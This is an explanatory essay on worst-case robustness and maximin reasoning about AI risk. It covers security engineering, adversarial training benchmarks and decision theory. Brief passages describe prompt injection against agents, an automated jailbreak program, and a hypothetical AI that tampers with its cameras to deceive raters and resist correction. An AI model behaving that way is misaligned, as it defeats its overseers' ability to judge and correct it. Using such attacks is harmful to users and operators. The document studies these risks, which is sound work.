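# Worst-case robustness of AI systems and worst-case reasoning about AI risk

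## Background: one phrase, two claims

In debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), the phrase "worst case" stands for two different ideas. The first is a requirement that a system behave acceptably even on the inputs that are worst for it. The second is a rule that decision-makers should judge each option by the worst outcome it could lead to. A person can hold either idea without the other. Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer who writes about computer security, comes close to holding only the first. Since the 1990s he has told designers to assume the worst about whoever will attack their systems, but in 2010 he argued that "worst-case thinking" produces bad policy.

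### Assuming the worst about attackers

Schneier (1997), in *Cryptography, Security and the Future*, told designers that it is "always better to assume the worst". He advised them to assume that attackers are more skilled than they actually are and that technology will soon do things it cannot do yet, and to build in more security than is needed today. He reasoned that an attacker needs to find only one vulnerability, so a defender has to protect against all of them.

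Schneier's *The Security Mindset* (2008) made the habit of thought behind this advice widely known. He writes that someone with a security mindset asks how to make a thing fail, whereas an engineer asks how to make it work. One of his examples came from a student in a computer security course at the University of Washington, who had collected her car from a dealership after a service by giving the attendant only her last name. She then considered how a thief could do the same.

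The dealership's counter is a *system*, meaning anything people set up to do a job. The name a visitor gives is an *input*, something the system has to respond to. Handing the car to someone who does not own it is a *failure*. A thief who finds out customers' names and tries them at the counter is an *adversary*, meaning a person, program or process that searches for inputs on which a system fails. The counter's average-case performance, which weights each input by how often it occurs in ordinary use, is good because nearly everyone who asks for a car owns it. But an adversary can make a rare bad input frequent, since a thief who learns the trick can come back every week.

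In the comments under Schneier's essay, several readers objected that good engineers think about failure too. Another reader replied that engineers mostly study failures nobody intends, such as a flood that softens the soil under a building, while security people study failures that somebody causes on purpose. He added that accidents are often far more common than attacks, so in practice it can be wiser to listen to the engineer. That seems right, and it is a reason not to treat the security mindset as a complete theory of safety.

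An adversary can also use inputs that the designers never thought of as inputs. Schneier (1999), in *Risks of Relying on Cryptography*, recalled an employee of the US National Security Agency describing a sneaky attack that had broken a system. When Schneier said, "That's cheating," the man looked at him as if he came from another planet. By then attackers had broken smart cards by measuring their calculation times and power use, and no designer had listed the power supply as a way for a card's secrets to leak.

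No system is robust against an attacker who can do anything, so a demand for worst-case robustness needs limits. Security engineers set them with a *threat model*, a statement of what an adversary is assumed to know, want and be able to do. In *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks*, Schneier (1997) asked designers to start with a threat model that covers what the system protects, from whom and for how long. The essay also illustrates why ordinary testing is not enough. Opening a safe with the correct combination shows that it works, but is no evidence that it will keep out a safecracker.

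The demand applies directly to AI. AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, and they read a lot of text written by strangers. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (OODA stands for observe, orient, decide and act), Schneier and Raghavan (2025) argued that an agent has to read untrusted sources to be useful, so the access that makes it valuable also exposes it to attack. An agent that copes with almost every web page may still be unsafe to trust with private files if an attacker can write the page on which it fails.

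### The objections to worst-case thinking

At a security conference in 2010, a moderator asked a panel of experts for their nightmare scenarios, and they described attacks on the power grid and the financial system. Schneier said later that day that his own nightmare was people who keep talking about their nightmare scenarios. In the essay that followed, *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, Schneier (2010) described worst-case thinking as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He called it an extension of the precautionary principle, a family of principles that call for protective action against serious harm before anyone has established its probability.

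He had four objections to worst-case thinking. It looks at what could go wrong and neglects the rest of the cost-benefit analysis. It begs the question by assuming that whoever proposes an action must prove the worst case impossible. It can support either side of an argument. For example, a nuclear power plant could melt down, but without the plant the country could run short of power and slide into anarchy. Finally, it validates ignorance, because people focus on what they can imagine at the expense of what they know.

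Schneier did not reconcile his criticism of worst-case thinking with his advice to designers, and he listed "bad systems design" among the results of such thinking. The two positions are still consistent, because his objections do not undermine the advice, which accounted for costs from the start. In the 1997 essay where he told designers to assume the worst, he also wrote that no one can guarantee complete security and that a good system balances what is possible against what is acceptable. Cash and cheques, for example, remain in use despite counterfeiting and alteration because their convenience outweighs the losses.

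Assuming a clever attacker also does not lead to opposite conclusions. A lock that holds against a skilled burglar will hold against a clumsy one, so a designer who overrates the burglar has usually only wasted some money. (A lock that traps residents in a fire is an exception, so the designer has to include fires among the conditions the lock must handle.) An official deciding whether to close the airspace around a volcano has no such safe choice. Planes may crash if they fly through the ash, but grounding them, as Schneier pointed out, keeps organs from arriving in time for transplant operations.

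The remaining objections concern proof and ignorance. Schneier thought that no test could show a system to be free of flaws, so he could hardly have asked designers to prove a break-in impossible. He asked for a margin of error and justified it by the long record of past attacks. On decisions, he accepted that whoever wants to change the status quo must meet a burden of proof before acting, but he objected to a burden so heavy that nobody could meet it.

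The design advice and the 2010 essay both deal with adversaries, since the essay is mainly about terrorism and terrorists look for weaknesses just as burglars do. But the design advice is about how to build something that somebody will attack, while the essay is about whether a society should build it at all and how much it should give up to be safer. A government could require the control room of a nuclear plant to withstand very capable intruders and still decide whether to build the plant by weighing how likely each outcome is.

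### A demand, a rule and a forecast

The first claim is that a system should have *worst-case robustness*, meaning that its behaviour stays acceptable on every input in a stated set. The second is that people should choose by *maximin*, which means taking the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad and ignoring the probabilities. People often mistake a *pessimistic forecast*, the belief that a bad outcome is likely, for one of these claims.

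| | What it concerns | What "worst" ranges over | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case robustness (a demand) | A system | The inputs in a stated set | Whoever builds, tests or approves the system |
| Maximin (a rule) | A choice between options | The states of the world that could decide how each option turns out | Whoever has to choose |
| Pessimistic forecast (a belief) | The future | Nothing; it gives a high probability to a bad outcome | Anyone who estimates a risk |

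A state of the world is a way things might be that the chooser does not control, such as whether it will rain. Someone who follows maximin, and who minds getting wet more than carrying an umbrella, takes the umbrella whenever rain is possible, however unlikely. Most people would check the forecast first. They can read a 30% chance of rain tomorrow as a *degree of belief*, meaning how strongly the forecaster expects rain on a day that will happen only once. Probabilities of unprecedented events, including disasters involving AI, are usually degrees of belief.

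The main rival to maximin is to use such probabilities to choose the option with the highest *expected value*. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of a $200 repair has an expected cost of $20, so a person who reasons only by expected value will pay $15 to insure against it but not $30.

In 2010, Schneier was criticizing a cruder kind of reasoning than maximin, in which people fix on one terrible outcome and act as if it were certain. Such people can argue for or against the power plant, depending on which outcome they pick. Maximin does give an answer, because it requires the chooser to compare the worst outcomes of all the options, although the answer may depend on who can describe the worse outcome. Schneier's complaint about extreme but improbable risks applies directly to maximin.

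Suppose a hospital is considering an AI system that sorts patients' messages by urgency. A robustness requirement might be that the system marks every message about chest pain as urgent, however the patient words or misspells it. Engineers can work on that without any view about whether the hospital should buy the system. The hospital's board has to make that decision. If it buys the system, the worst outcome may be that nurses come to rely on it and stop reading the messages themselves. If it doesn't, an exhausted nurse may miss an urgent message. Which outcome occurs depends partly on things that are not inputs to the software, such as how nurses behave a year later. The board could decide by maximin or by expected value and still require the same robustness from the engineers.

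(There is a further use of the phrase. In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* it means safety work that aims to prevent astronomical amounts of suffering, which is a choice of priority among outcomes.)

### Why the forecast is separate

In November 2026, Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He helped develop the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover: AI systems that pursue goals would be in charge on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. On a podcast a week later, speaking for himself rather than the board, Christiano put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin,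 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

Christiano's 10% estimate of the chance of a takeover does not determine which inputs an AI system must handle or what rule a government should use to make decisions. Under expected-value reasoning, a rise from 1% to 10% gives the same disaster ten times the weight, whereas under maximin it makes no difference as long as a takeover is possible at all. Constantin reported that Christiano also called for AI companies to halt work on better training algorithms until they can keep thieves from stealing the results. That recommendation depends on premises about thieves and rivals as well as the forecast, so a person could accept his 10% estimate and reject the recommendation.

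Christiano's earlier research applies this demand without assuming that disaster is certain. In *My research methodology* (2021), he looks for a training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends with an AI deceiving its makers and resisting correction. He tried this on a simple design in which an AI predicts what its cameras will show if it follows a given plan, people rate the predicted footage, and the AI then searches for plans that would rate highly. In the failure story, the AI finds a plan that tampers with the cameras so that they show false footage that people would rate highly. Christiano thought that something like this was "pretty likely eventually" but far from certain, and that it might take a long time. He rejected the design anyway, because one plausible story of failure was enough to rule it out. He didn't think the problem was hopeless, and gave himself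 a 25–50% chance of finding a method that passed.

Schneier has made the demand, though his own forecast is much milder. In 2023 he signed a public statement that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI, then explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He grouped AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war as "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over".

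Worst-case design can even be a reason for optimism. In October 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green warned that AI might come to far outperform people at breaking codes. Schneier (2026) replied in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* that he was more optimistic because he had more faith in cryptographers' habit of over-engineering. His optimism rests on designers having assumed attackers stronger than any they had met.

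Schneier has become more pessimistic about other matters. By his account, AI systems that hack other systems on their own, without malice, were mostly science fiction in 2022. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, Schneier (2026) wrote that this was happening more and more and was potentially the most destabilizing form of AI hacking. His advice to designers did not need revising, because in 1997 he had already told them to expect technology to do things it could not yet do.

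## Demanding good behaviour on the worst input

Engineers need a way to score a system's behaviour before they can require it to be acceptable. In machine learning the usual score is a *loss*, a number that gets larger as the system's response gets worse. The notation *L*(*f*, *x*) stands for the loss of system *f* on input *x*. For a program that labels photographs, the loss might be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. For a program that pays invoices, it might be the cost of each mistake in dollars.

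### From the average to the maximum

The average-case standard scores a system by its expected loss on inputs that arrive according to a distribution *D*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[L(f,x)]$$

The worst-case standard does without a distribution. It needs a set *X* of inputs that the system must handle, and the score is the largest loss on any of them:

$$\max_{x \in X} L(f,x)$$

A system has worst-case robustness if this maximum is no higher than the loss people have decided they can accept.

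Average-case and worst-case standards can rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose a company is choosing between two programs to pay its invoices. System A makes a mistake on 1 invoice in 100, and each mistake costs $10 to fix. System B makes a mistake on 1 invoice in 10 million, but each mistake sends $100,000 to a stranger. B is better on average, because its mistakes cost $0.01 per invoice compared with $0.10 for A, but A is better in the worst case, because it loses $10 rather than $100,000.

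The company would have trouble discovering B's fault by trying B out. If it ran B on a million ordinary invoices, it would have about a 90% chance of seeing no mistakes. To find the maximum, it would have to search deliberately for bad inputs.

Between the average and the maximum lies the quantile standard. Here the score is the smallest loss *t* that the system stays within on all but a fraction *ρ* of inputs:

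$$\min\{\,t : \Pr_{x \sim D}[L(f,x) \le t] \ge 1-\rho\,\}$$

With *ρ* = 0.01 this is the 99th percentile. Brooker (2026) notes in *Lorenz and Little* that many people who operate computer systems think about delays this way. If the 99th percentile is 100 milliseconds, 99 requests in 100 finish within that time.

A quantile doesn't measure how large the losses are beyond it. At the 99.9th percentile A's loss is $10 and B's is zero, and B's stays at zero until *ρ* falls below 1 in 10 million. A common remedy is to average the losses over the worst fraction *ρ* of cases, a measure known in finance as conditional value at risk. Over the worst 1 invoice in 100, A costs $10 on average and B costs $1. Over the worst 1 in 1,000 they tie at $10, and for any smaller fraction A is better. Which program is better therefore depends on *ρ*, and no property of the software determines what *ρ* should be.

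### Training against an attacker

Much of what researchers know about worst-case robustness comes from image classifiers, which are programs that label photographs. An attacker can often make one give a wrong label by changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the result an *adversarial example*. The most common defence is *adversarial training*, for which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out this objective:

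$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta,\, x+\delta)\Big]$$

Here *θ* stands for the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, *x* is a photograph, *δ* is a change to its pixels and *ε* is the largest change the attacker may make. The inner part of the formula describes an attack program that searches, for each photograph, for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The program typically works out whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss, moves every pixel a small step in that direction, and repeats this several times. The outer part describes training, which adjusts *θ* to reduce the loss on the altered photographs, averaged over the whole collection.

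So the objective takes the maximum loss over small changes to each photograph, then averages over photographs. A model can do well on it while failing completely on a small share of them. The strict worst-case standard is much harsher, because if *X* contains every photograph in the collection, a single wrong label makes the worst-case loss 1. None of the leading classifiers meets that standard, since all of them mislabel some unaltered photographs.

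The limit *ε* is part of the threat model, and Madry and colleagues asked for a precise definition of the permitted attacks before anyone trains a model. Rotating the picture, or putting a sticker on the object before it is photographed, may fall outside that definition, in which case the training gives no guarantee about the result.

### What the leading classifiers achieve

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares classifiers on ordinary photographs and on photographs altered by an attacker. Its best-known test uses small colour pictures of ten kinds of object. The attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The leaderboard uses AutoAttack, which combines four methods of attack. Researchers widely accept AutoAttack as a strong test, as Bunzel (2026) explains in *VanillaBench*.

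In April 2026 the leading model labelled 93.68% of the unaltered pictures correctly, but only 73.71% under attack, so the attack caused errors on about one picture in five. A model with ordinary training did slightly better on unaltered pictures, at 94.78%, but scored 0.0% under attack.

Even the 73.71% is an upper limit, because a failed attack does not prove that no attack would work. The model in second place scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a stronger attack lowered its score to 73.10%. Another model's score fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. A mathematical proof would remove the doubt, but models with such proofs have been less accurate. One small model from 2020 is proven to label 32.24% of the pictures correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes, but it labels only 44.73% correctly when they are unaltered.

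Bunzel's comparison suggests that robustness reduces ordinary accuracy by more than the gap between 93.68% and 94.78% implies. The leading robust model is a larger network than the ordinary one beside it on the leaderboard, and it was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on the same pictures, so the robust leader makes about twelve times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. Across the 98 robust models in this test, ordinary accuracy averaged 7.6 percentage points below that of ordinary models with the same or a similar design.

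The gap is wider on a harder test with 100 kinds of object, where the leader on RobustBench scores 75.22% on unaltered pictures and 42.66% under attack. Scores under attack have improved since Madry and colleagues' paper, whose model scores only 44.04% on the test with ten kinds of object. But Bunzel points out that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

Some researchers think this is too much to give up for protection against changes that would rarely happen by chance. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposed requiring robustness "to most rather than to all perturbations". In effect, it replaced the maximum inside the adversarial training objective with a quantile. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods by all three standards, using one network design and the same ten kinds of object.

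| Training method | Right on unaltered pictures | Right for at least 99% of random small changes | Right under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | about 85% | 0.0% |
| With random noise added | 94.17% | about 89% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | about 82% | 46.34% |

Zhang and colleagues gave the figures in the middle column as shares of the pictures that each model had labelled correctly to begin with. On that measure adversarial training looks best, at 98%, compared with 95% for training with noise and 90% for ordinary training. The table converts the figures to shares of all pictures, and adversarial training comes last. Its advantage returns when the noise gets stronger. With random changes four times as large, the adversarially trained model kept a correct label 95% of the time on average, compared with 47% for the ordinary one.

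The appropriate standard depends on where the changes come from. Random noise is a reasonable stand-in for a dusty lens but a poor one for an attacker. The ordinary model withstood nearly all random changes on most pictures, but AutoAttack found a harmful change for almost every one of those pictures. Researchers are still working on the middle standard. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) gave the most extreme adversarial examples less weight during training and found that their models resisted random changes better.

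### Whether anyone can meet the standard

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris published a list of reasons for assuming the worst, and readers debated in the comments how hard worst-case problems are. One thought that worst-case assumptions were often much easier to reason about than realistic ones, and that proofs about average cases tend to be painful and come much later.

A maximum is set by a single input, whereas an average depends on every input that can occur. A programmer can work out the longest time a sorting program could take on a list of a given length by finding the starting order that slows it most, but the average time depends on how long the program takes on every order and how often each order turns up.

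Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who wrote his doctoral thesis on worst-case assumptions, disagreed. He replied that solving a machine learning problem under such assumptions is usually impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorems. According to the introductory website AISafety.info, these theorems show that every learning algorithm does equally well on average over all possible learning tasks.

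Suppose a program has to predict each digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, and any sequence is possible. For any fixed rule the program follows, there is a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of its prediction. Every such program is therefore wrong every time in the worst case.

David Dalrymple, another AI safety researcher, drew the opposite lesson from the theorems. In a comment that *What are the no free lunch theorems* quotes, he wrote that solving such problems in the worst case is "too easy, so easy it's trivial", because a brute-force search is already optimal by that standard. Likewise, in the digit example, if all fixed rules share the same bad worst case, none can be beaten on it, so the designer can pick any of them and call it optimal.

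Steinhardt answered that people want an *acceptable* solution, and that the solution with the best worst case will usually be unacceptably bad. Dalrymple agreed. Finding the system with the lowest maximum loss is often easier than finding the one with the lowest average loss, but getting the maximum below a fixed limit is harder than getting the average below it, because the average cannot exceed the maximum. For example, if a system's loss stays under $10 on every input in *X*, its average loss over inputs from *X* is also under $10. The reverse does not hold, as the System B example showed.

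That exchange resolves most of the disagreement. It matters for safety because worst-case robustness requires the maximum loss to be acceptable, and even the best system anyone could build may not achieve that. For example, researchers have spent years reducing the loss of image classifiers under attack, but a reduced loss can still be too high, just as a lock that opens for a quarter of burglars is still a bad lock.

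Designers can avoid the limits set by the no-free-lunch theorems by making assumptions, because the theorems apply only when every possible task counts, and real tasks are far more orderly. A designer can assume that most of the world behaves as it did in the training data and let an adversary control only one part of it, as RobustBench does with pixels. Steinhardt did not object to this, but he pointed out that there are many parts to choose from, so the worst case is not one simple assumption. He had tried a related approach that made a few statistical assumptions and assumed the worst case everywhere else, but it was far too brittle in practice because the statistical assumptions were unrealistic.

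For language models, it is hard even to say which inputs belong in *X*, because nobody has an equivalent of "8 steps per pixel" for a paragraph of English. Steinhardt expected in 2021 that no technique then available would make a language model fully robust, and later results were in line with that. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes a program that uses one language model to write prompts that get another to produce content it is supposed to refuse. The program took 34 seconds on average to find a prompt that worked, at a cost of about three cents.

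### Low regret as a substitute

Another commenter replied to Steinhardt that the answer depends on the goal. Nobody can guarantee good predictions in the worst case, but low *regret* in the worst case is a sensible thing to aim for. Regret is the difference between the total loss of a learner over *T* rounds and the total loss of the best single alternative in some fixed set *G*:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(f_t, x_t) \;-\; \min_{g \in G} \sum_{t=1}^{T} L(g, x_t)$$

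Here *f*ₜ is the learner's choice in round *t*, and *x*ₜ is the input it receives. *Low-Regret Learning* (2012) notes that researchers have studied the problem for decades under several names, including "prediction with expert advice".

Suppose someone must choose each day which of ten weather forecasters to follow, and each forecast gets an error score from 0 (right) to 1 (badly wrong). A standard method gives each forecaster a weight, reduces the weight after every bad forecast, and picks a forecaster at random in proportion to the weights. Picking at random keeps an adversary from anticipating the choice, an idea that also appears in the minimax theorem of game theory. Over *T* days the expected regret is at most √(*T* ln 10 / 2), whatever the weather. For 10,000 days this bound is about 107, or roughly 0.01 a day.

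This guarantee holds in the worst case, with no assumption about how the weather behaves, but it is only relative to the best of the ten forecasters. If all ten are useless, a learner with low regret can be useless too.

Low regret is much less reassuring when a single mistake can be a disaster. *Online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* points out that regret in standard methods often grows in proportion to the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes. If a bad choice can cost $100,000 instead of $1, the guarantee for the forecaster problem allows regret of up to $10.7 million. This is equivalent to 107 disasters, so the guarantee is of little use if the learner may not survive the first one.

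The commenter who defended low regret also suggested a narrower goal, that a robot should never deliberately murder its owner, but left open whether anyone can achieve even that in the worst case. Demands of this kind can be easier to meet because they leave most of the system's behaviour unconstrained, and for some of them one response is safe on every input. The hospital program that must mark every message about chest pain as urgent could comply by marking every message urgent. That would be no help to the nurses, so the hospital would have to add an average-case requirement, such as a limit on how many routine messages the program marks as urgent in a normal week.

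### What a robustness requirement leaves open

A worst-case score doesn't measure how likely a system is to fail in use. If the number of attackers doubled, the leading classifier would still score 73.71% on the same test, but it would mislabel more pictures in use. Predicting the harm also requires knowing how often people will attack and how much harm a wrong label does. The same score might be good enough for an app that sorts holiday photographs but far too low for a camera that controls a locked door.

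As with the hospital's program, whether to buy a system is a separate question from whether it meets the worst-case requirement, because the loss doesn't account for what would happen without the system. Suppose the company with the invoices decides that no mistake may cost more than $5. Both programs fail this requirement. The company might still be better off with one of them if its clerks, who pay the invoices by hand, lose an average of $2 on each and once sent a million dollars to a fraudster.

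## Judging a choice by its worst outcome

The company that has to choose between two invoice programs and its own clerks could do so by maximin. If *v*(*a*, *s*) stands for how good the outcome is when it takes option *a* and the state of the world is *s*, it would take the option with the highest minimum value:

$$\max_{a}\;\min_{s}\; v(a,s)$$

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein (2024) gives an example with two options, stating only the best and worst outcome of each. In the table, both options are assumed to do well in the same state.

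| | Good state | Bad state | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 10 | −5 | −5 |
| Second option | 15 | −6 | −6 |

Under maximin the chooser takes the first option, because −5 is better than −6. The 10 and the 15 don't affect the choice, which would be the same even if the second option could yield 15 million. Sunstein thinks the first option is attractive if the gap between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death. If the chooser hardly cares about that gap and 15 is much better than 10, he sees little reason to take the first option.

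### Less extreme rules

Decision theorists have proposed several rules that keep some of maximin's caution but use more of the table. One is *minimax regret*, in which the chooser takes the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given state is how much less it is worth than the best option in that state. The learner's regret in the forecaster problem was a similar gap, added up over many rounds.

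*Maxmin expected utility*, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, is a decision rule for someone who can narrow a probability down only to a range. Utility measures how much someone values an outcome. The chooser calculates each option's expected utility using the probability in the range that is least favourable to that option, then picks the option with the highest result.

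The philosopher Lara Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, uses a single probability but lets cautious people give bad outcomes extra weight. When an option has two possible outcomes and the better one has probability *p*, its *risk-weighted expected utility* is

$$u_{\text{worst}} + r(p)\,(u_{\text{best}} - u_{\text{worst}})$$

The function *r* represents the chooser's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 30% chance of the better outcome counts as only 9%.

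| Rule | Assumed chance of the good state | First option | Second option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | None | Worst value: −5 | Worst value: −6 | First |
| Minimax regret | None | Largest regret: 15 − 10 = 5 | Largest regret: −5 − (−6) = 1 | Second |
| Maxmin expected utility | 10% to 50% | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5 | 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × (−6) = −3.9 | First |
| Risk-weighted, with *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 30% | −5 + 0.09 × 15 = −3.65 | −6 + 0.09 × 21 = −4.11 | First |
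| Expected value | 30% | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−5) = −0.5 | 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × (−6) = 0.3 | Second |

The last three rules respond to evidence. For example, if the chooser learned that the chance of the good state was at least 20%, maxmin expected utility would switch to the second option, which would score −1.8 against −2. Maxmin expected utility becomes maximin when the range of probabilities runs from 0 to 1, and Buchak's formula becomes maximin when *r*(*p*) is zero for every *p* below 1.

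An odd weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would pick can change the choice between the others. Suppose a third option becomes available that is worth −10 in the good state and 2 in the bad one. The three options' largest regrets are now 7, 8 and 25, so the chooser switches from the second option to the first.

Buchak's own example is a student choosing between music school and law school. A successful career in music is worth 10 to her, a successful career in law is worth 1, and failure in either is worth 0. She has a 10% chance of succeeding in music and a 99% chance in law. Music school has the higher expected utility, 1 to 0.99. But with *r*(*p*) = *p*², law school has the higher value, 0.98 to 0.1, and it still would if success in music were worth 90. Maximin gives her no reason to prefer either school, because both can end in failure.

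Buchak thinks reasonable people can differ widely in how cautious they are, though she would call it too cautious to turn down music if the chance of success were 98%. Climate policy affects many people whose attitudes to risk are unknown, and she argues that a government should presume them to be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. The resulting policies often resemble those of the precautionary principle, but they still depend on what precautions cost. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak added that this kind of caution supports the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does.

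### The case for maximin

The best-known defence of maximin comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, though he did not recommend it as a general rule. In *A Theory of Justice*, published in 1971 and later revised, Rawls (1999) asks which principles of justice people would agree on if none of them knew what place they would have in society. He argues that people in this imaginary situation, which he calls the original position, would insist on equal basic liberties and would allow economic inequality only where it helps the worst off. He observes that a person would design the same society if an enemy were going to assign him his place in it.

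Rawls adds that the people in the original position have no such enemy and should not reason from false premises. He justifies their caution instead by three conditions: the chooser has no trustworthy probabilities, cares very little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept some of the possible outcomes of the other options.

One of his examples has three decisions. The first could lose $700 or gain up to $1,200, the second could lose $800 or gain up to $1,400, and the third will gain between $500 and $800. Under maximin the chooser takes the third. That seems wise for someone who needs $500 for the rent, has no use for more, would be ruined by a $700 loss and has no idea how likely the loss is. It seems much less wise for a rich investor.

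Critics often object that the people in the original position must be unusually afraid of risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* replies that their choice is irrevocable and sets the conditions for every later choice they make. Even someone who loves gambling would want to avoid being born into a society that forbids it. The entry also reports that Rawls later gave only a minor role to his first condition, that people don't know the odds. If so, the argument for maximin depends more on what they stand to gain and lose.

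Stephen Gardiner, an environmental philosopher, turned the three conditions into a rule for policy in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). Sunstein quotes the paper's opening example, in which option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities has good reason to choose B. Gardiner's rule, the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle, is to take precautions against the worst case whenever all three conditions hold. He thought climate change met them because the climate's complexity makes probabilities unreliable, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions.

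Gardiner also required the worst case to be realistic. Otherwise, anyone could block a proposal by inventing a terrible enough story about it, as Schneier complained of the arguments for and against a nuclear power plant. But dismissing a story as unrealistic is already a judgement about its probability, as Sunstein points out. Gardiner's principle therefore uses probability to decide which outcomes count and then ignores it. An outcome that is barely realistic enough gets full weight, while a slightly less likely one gets none. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects instead that some precautions navigators take fit people's intuitions better than Gardiner's rule does, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong.

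The philosopher Jon Elster made a narrower argument about nuclear power in 1983. He would use maximin when the chooser can identify the worst case and all the options have the same best consequences. If a country could get all the electricity it wants with or without reactors, it would give up nothing in the best case by choosing the source with the milder worst case. This argument still relies on forecasts, because the country has to know what its alternatives can deliver. Elster wrote that solar, wind and water power were too doubtful to be more than "interesting side options". Sunstein quotes that remark and asks what probability judgement lay behind it.

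### Harsanyi's critique

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in New York, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago that she can take only if she flies there the next day. The plane might crash, so under maximin she has to refuse the Chicago job, no matter how safe flying is or how much she wants the job. By the same reasoning, she could never cross a street. Harsanyi thought it irrational to let a choice depend wholly on an unlikely disaster, however small its probability.

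Rawls had already discussed a starker case, in which one option yields either 0 or *n* and the other yields either 1/*n* or 1, for any whole number *n*. If *n* is a million, someone who follows maximin gives up a chance of a million to be sure of at least a millionth. Rawls agreed that this is irrational for large *n*, but replied that questions of social justice do not take this form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the cautious choice would be rational for someone who needs 1/*n* to stay alive. That is true, but 1/*n* is then a poor measure of what the payoff is worth to that person, and expected-utility reasoning could lead to the same choice if it used a realistic value. This supports Harsanyi's claim that maximin gives sensible advice only where it roughly agrees with expected utility.

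Harsanyi also argued that people who follow maximin in effect give the worst outcome a probability of one, or nearly one. This fairly describes the New Yorker, who has only one disaster to worry about. But a farmer might have to choose between a crop that fails in a drought and one that fails in a flood. Under maximin, he judges the first crop as if a drought were certain and the second as if a flood were certain. He couldn't believe both about the same summer, so following maximin is not the same as holding a pessimistic forecast.

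Some of Harsanyi's other examples concern a different principle with the same name. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, wrote that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things". The standard of fairness favours whoever is worst off. Harsanyi objected that it would require a doctor with a single dose of antibiotic to give it to a pneumonia patient who is dying of cancer anyway, rather than to one who is otherwise healthy. Rawls answered that he meant the standard for the basic institutions of society rather than for a doctor's decisions. Harsanyi replied that a country faces the same problem when it divides medical care among hundreds of thousands of patients. Their dispute is about how to divide benefits among people, so the New Yorker's flight is a better comparison for a decision about a risky technology.

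Most people seem to want something between Rawls's standard and Harsanyi's, which was to maximize average utility. Sunstein cites experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, who asked people how a society should distribute goods. Most rejected both standards and preferred the highest average that left nobody below a decent minimum. Sunstein finds a similar compromise plausible for precautions against risk.

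### Maximin applied to AI

Sunstein considers AI a possible case of *Knightian uncertainty*, in which people can name the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of uncertainty from measurable risk in 1921. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for an answer.

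A regulator can sometimes decide without knowing how likely each outcome is. If some use of AI will cost $500 million and its benefits will be between $600 million and $500 billion, a ban would be a mistake whatever the probabilities are. But Sunstein also imagines a technology whose costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion or more, with human extinction among the possible costs. Comparing the ranges does not settle that case. A regulator could give every outcome the same probability, but Sunstein regards that as arbitrary. He therefore considers whether regulators should use maximin, and discusses several objections to it.

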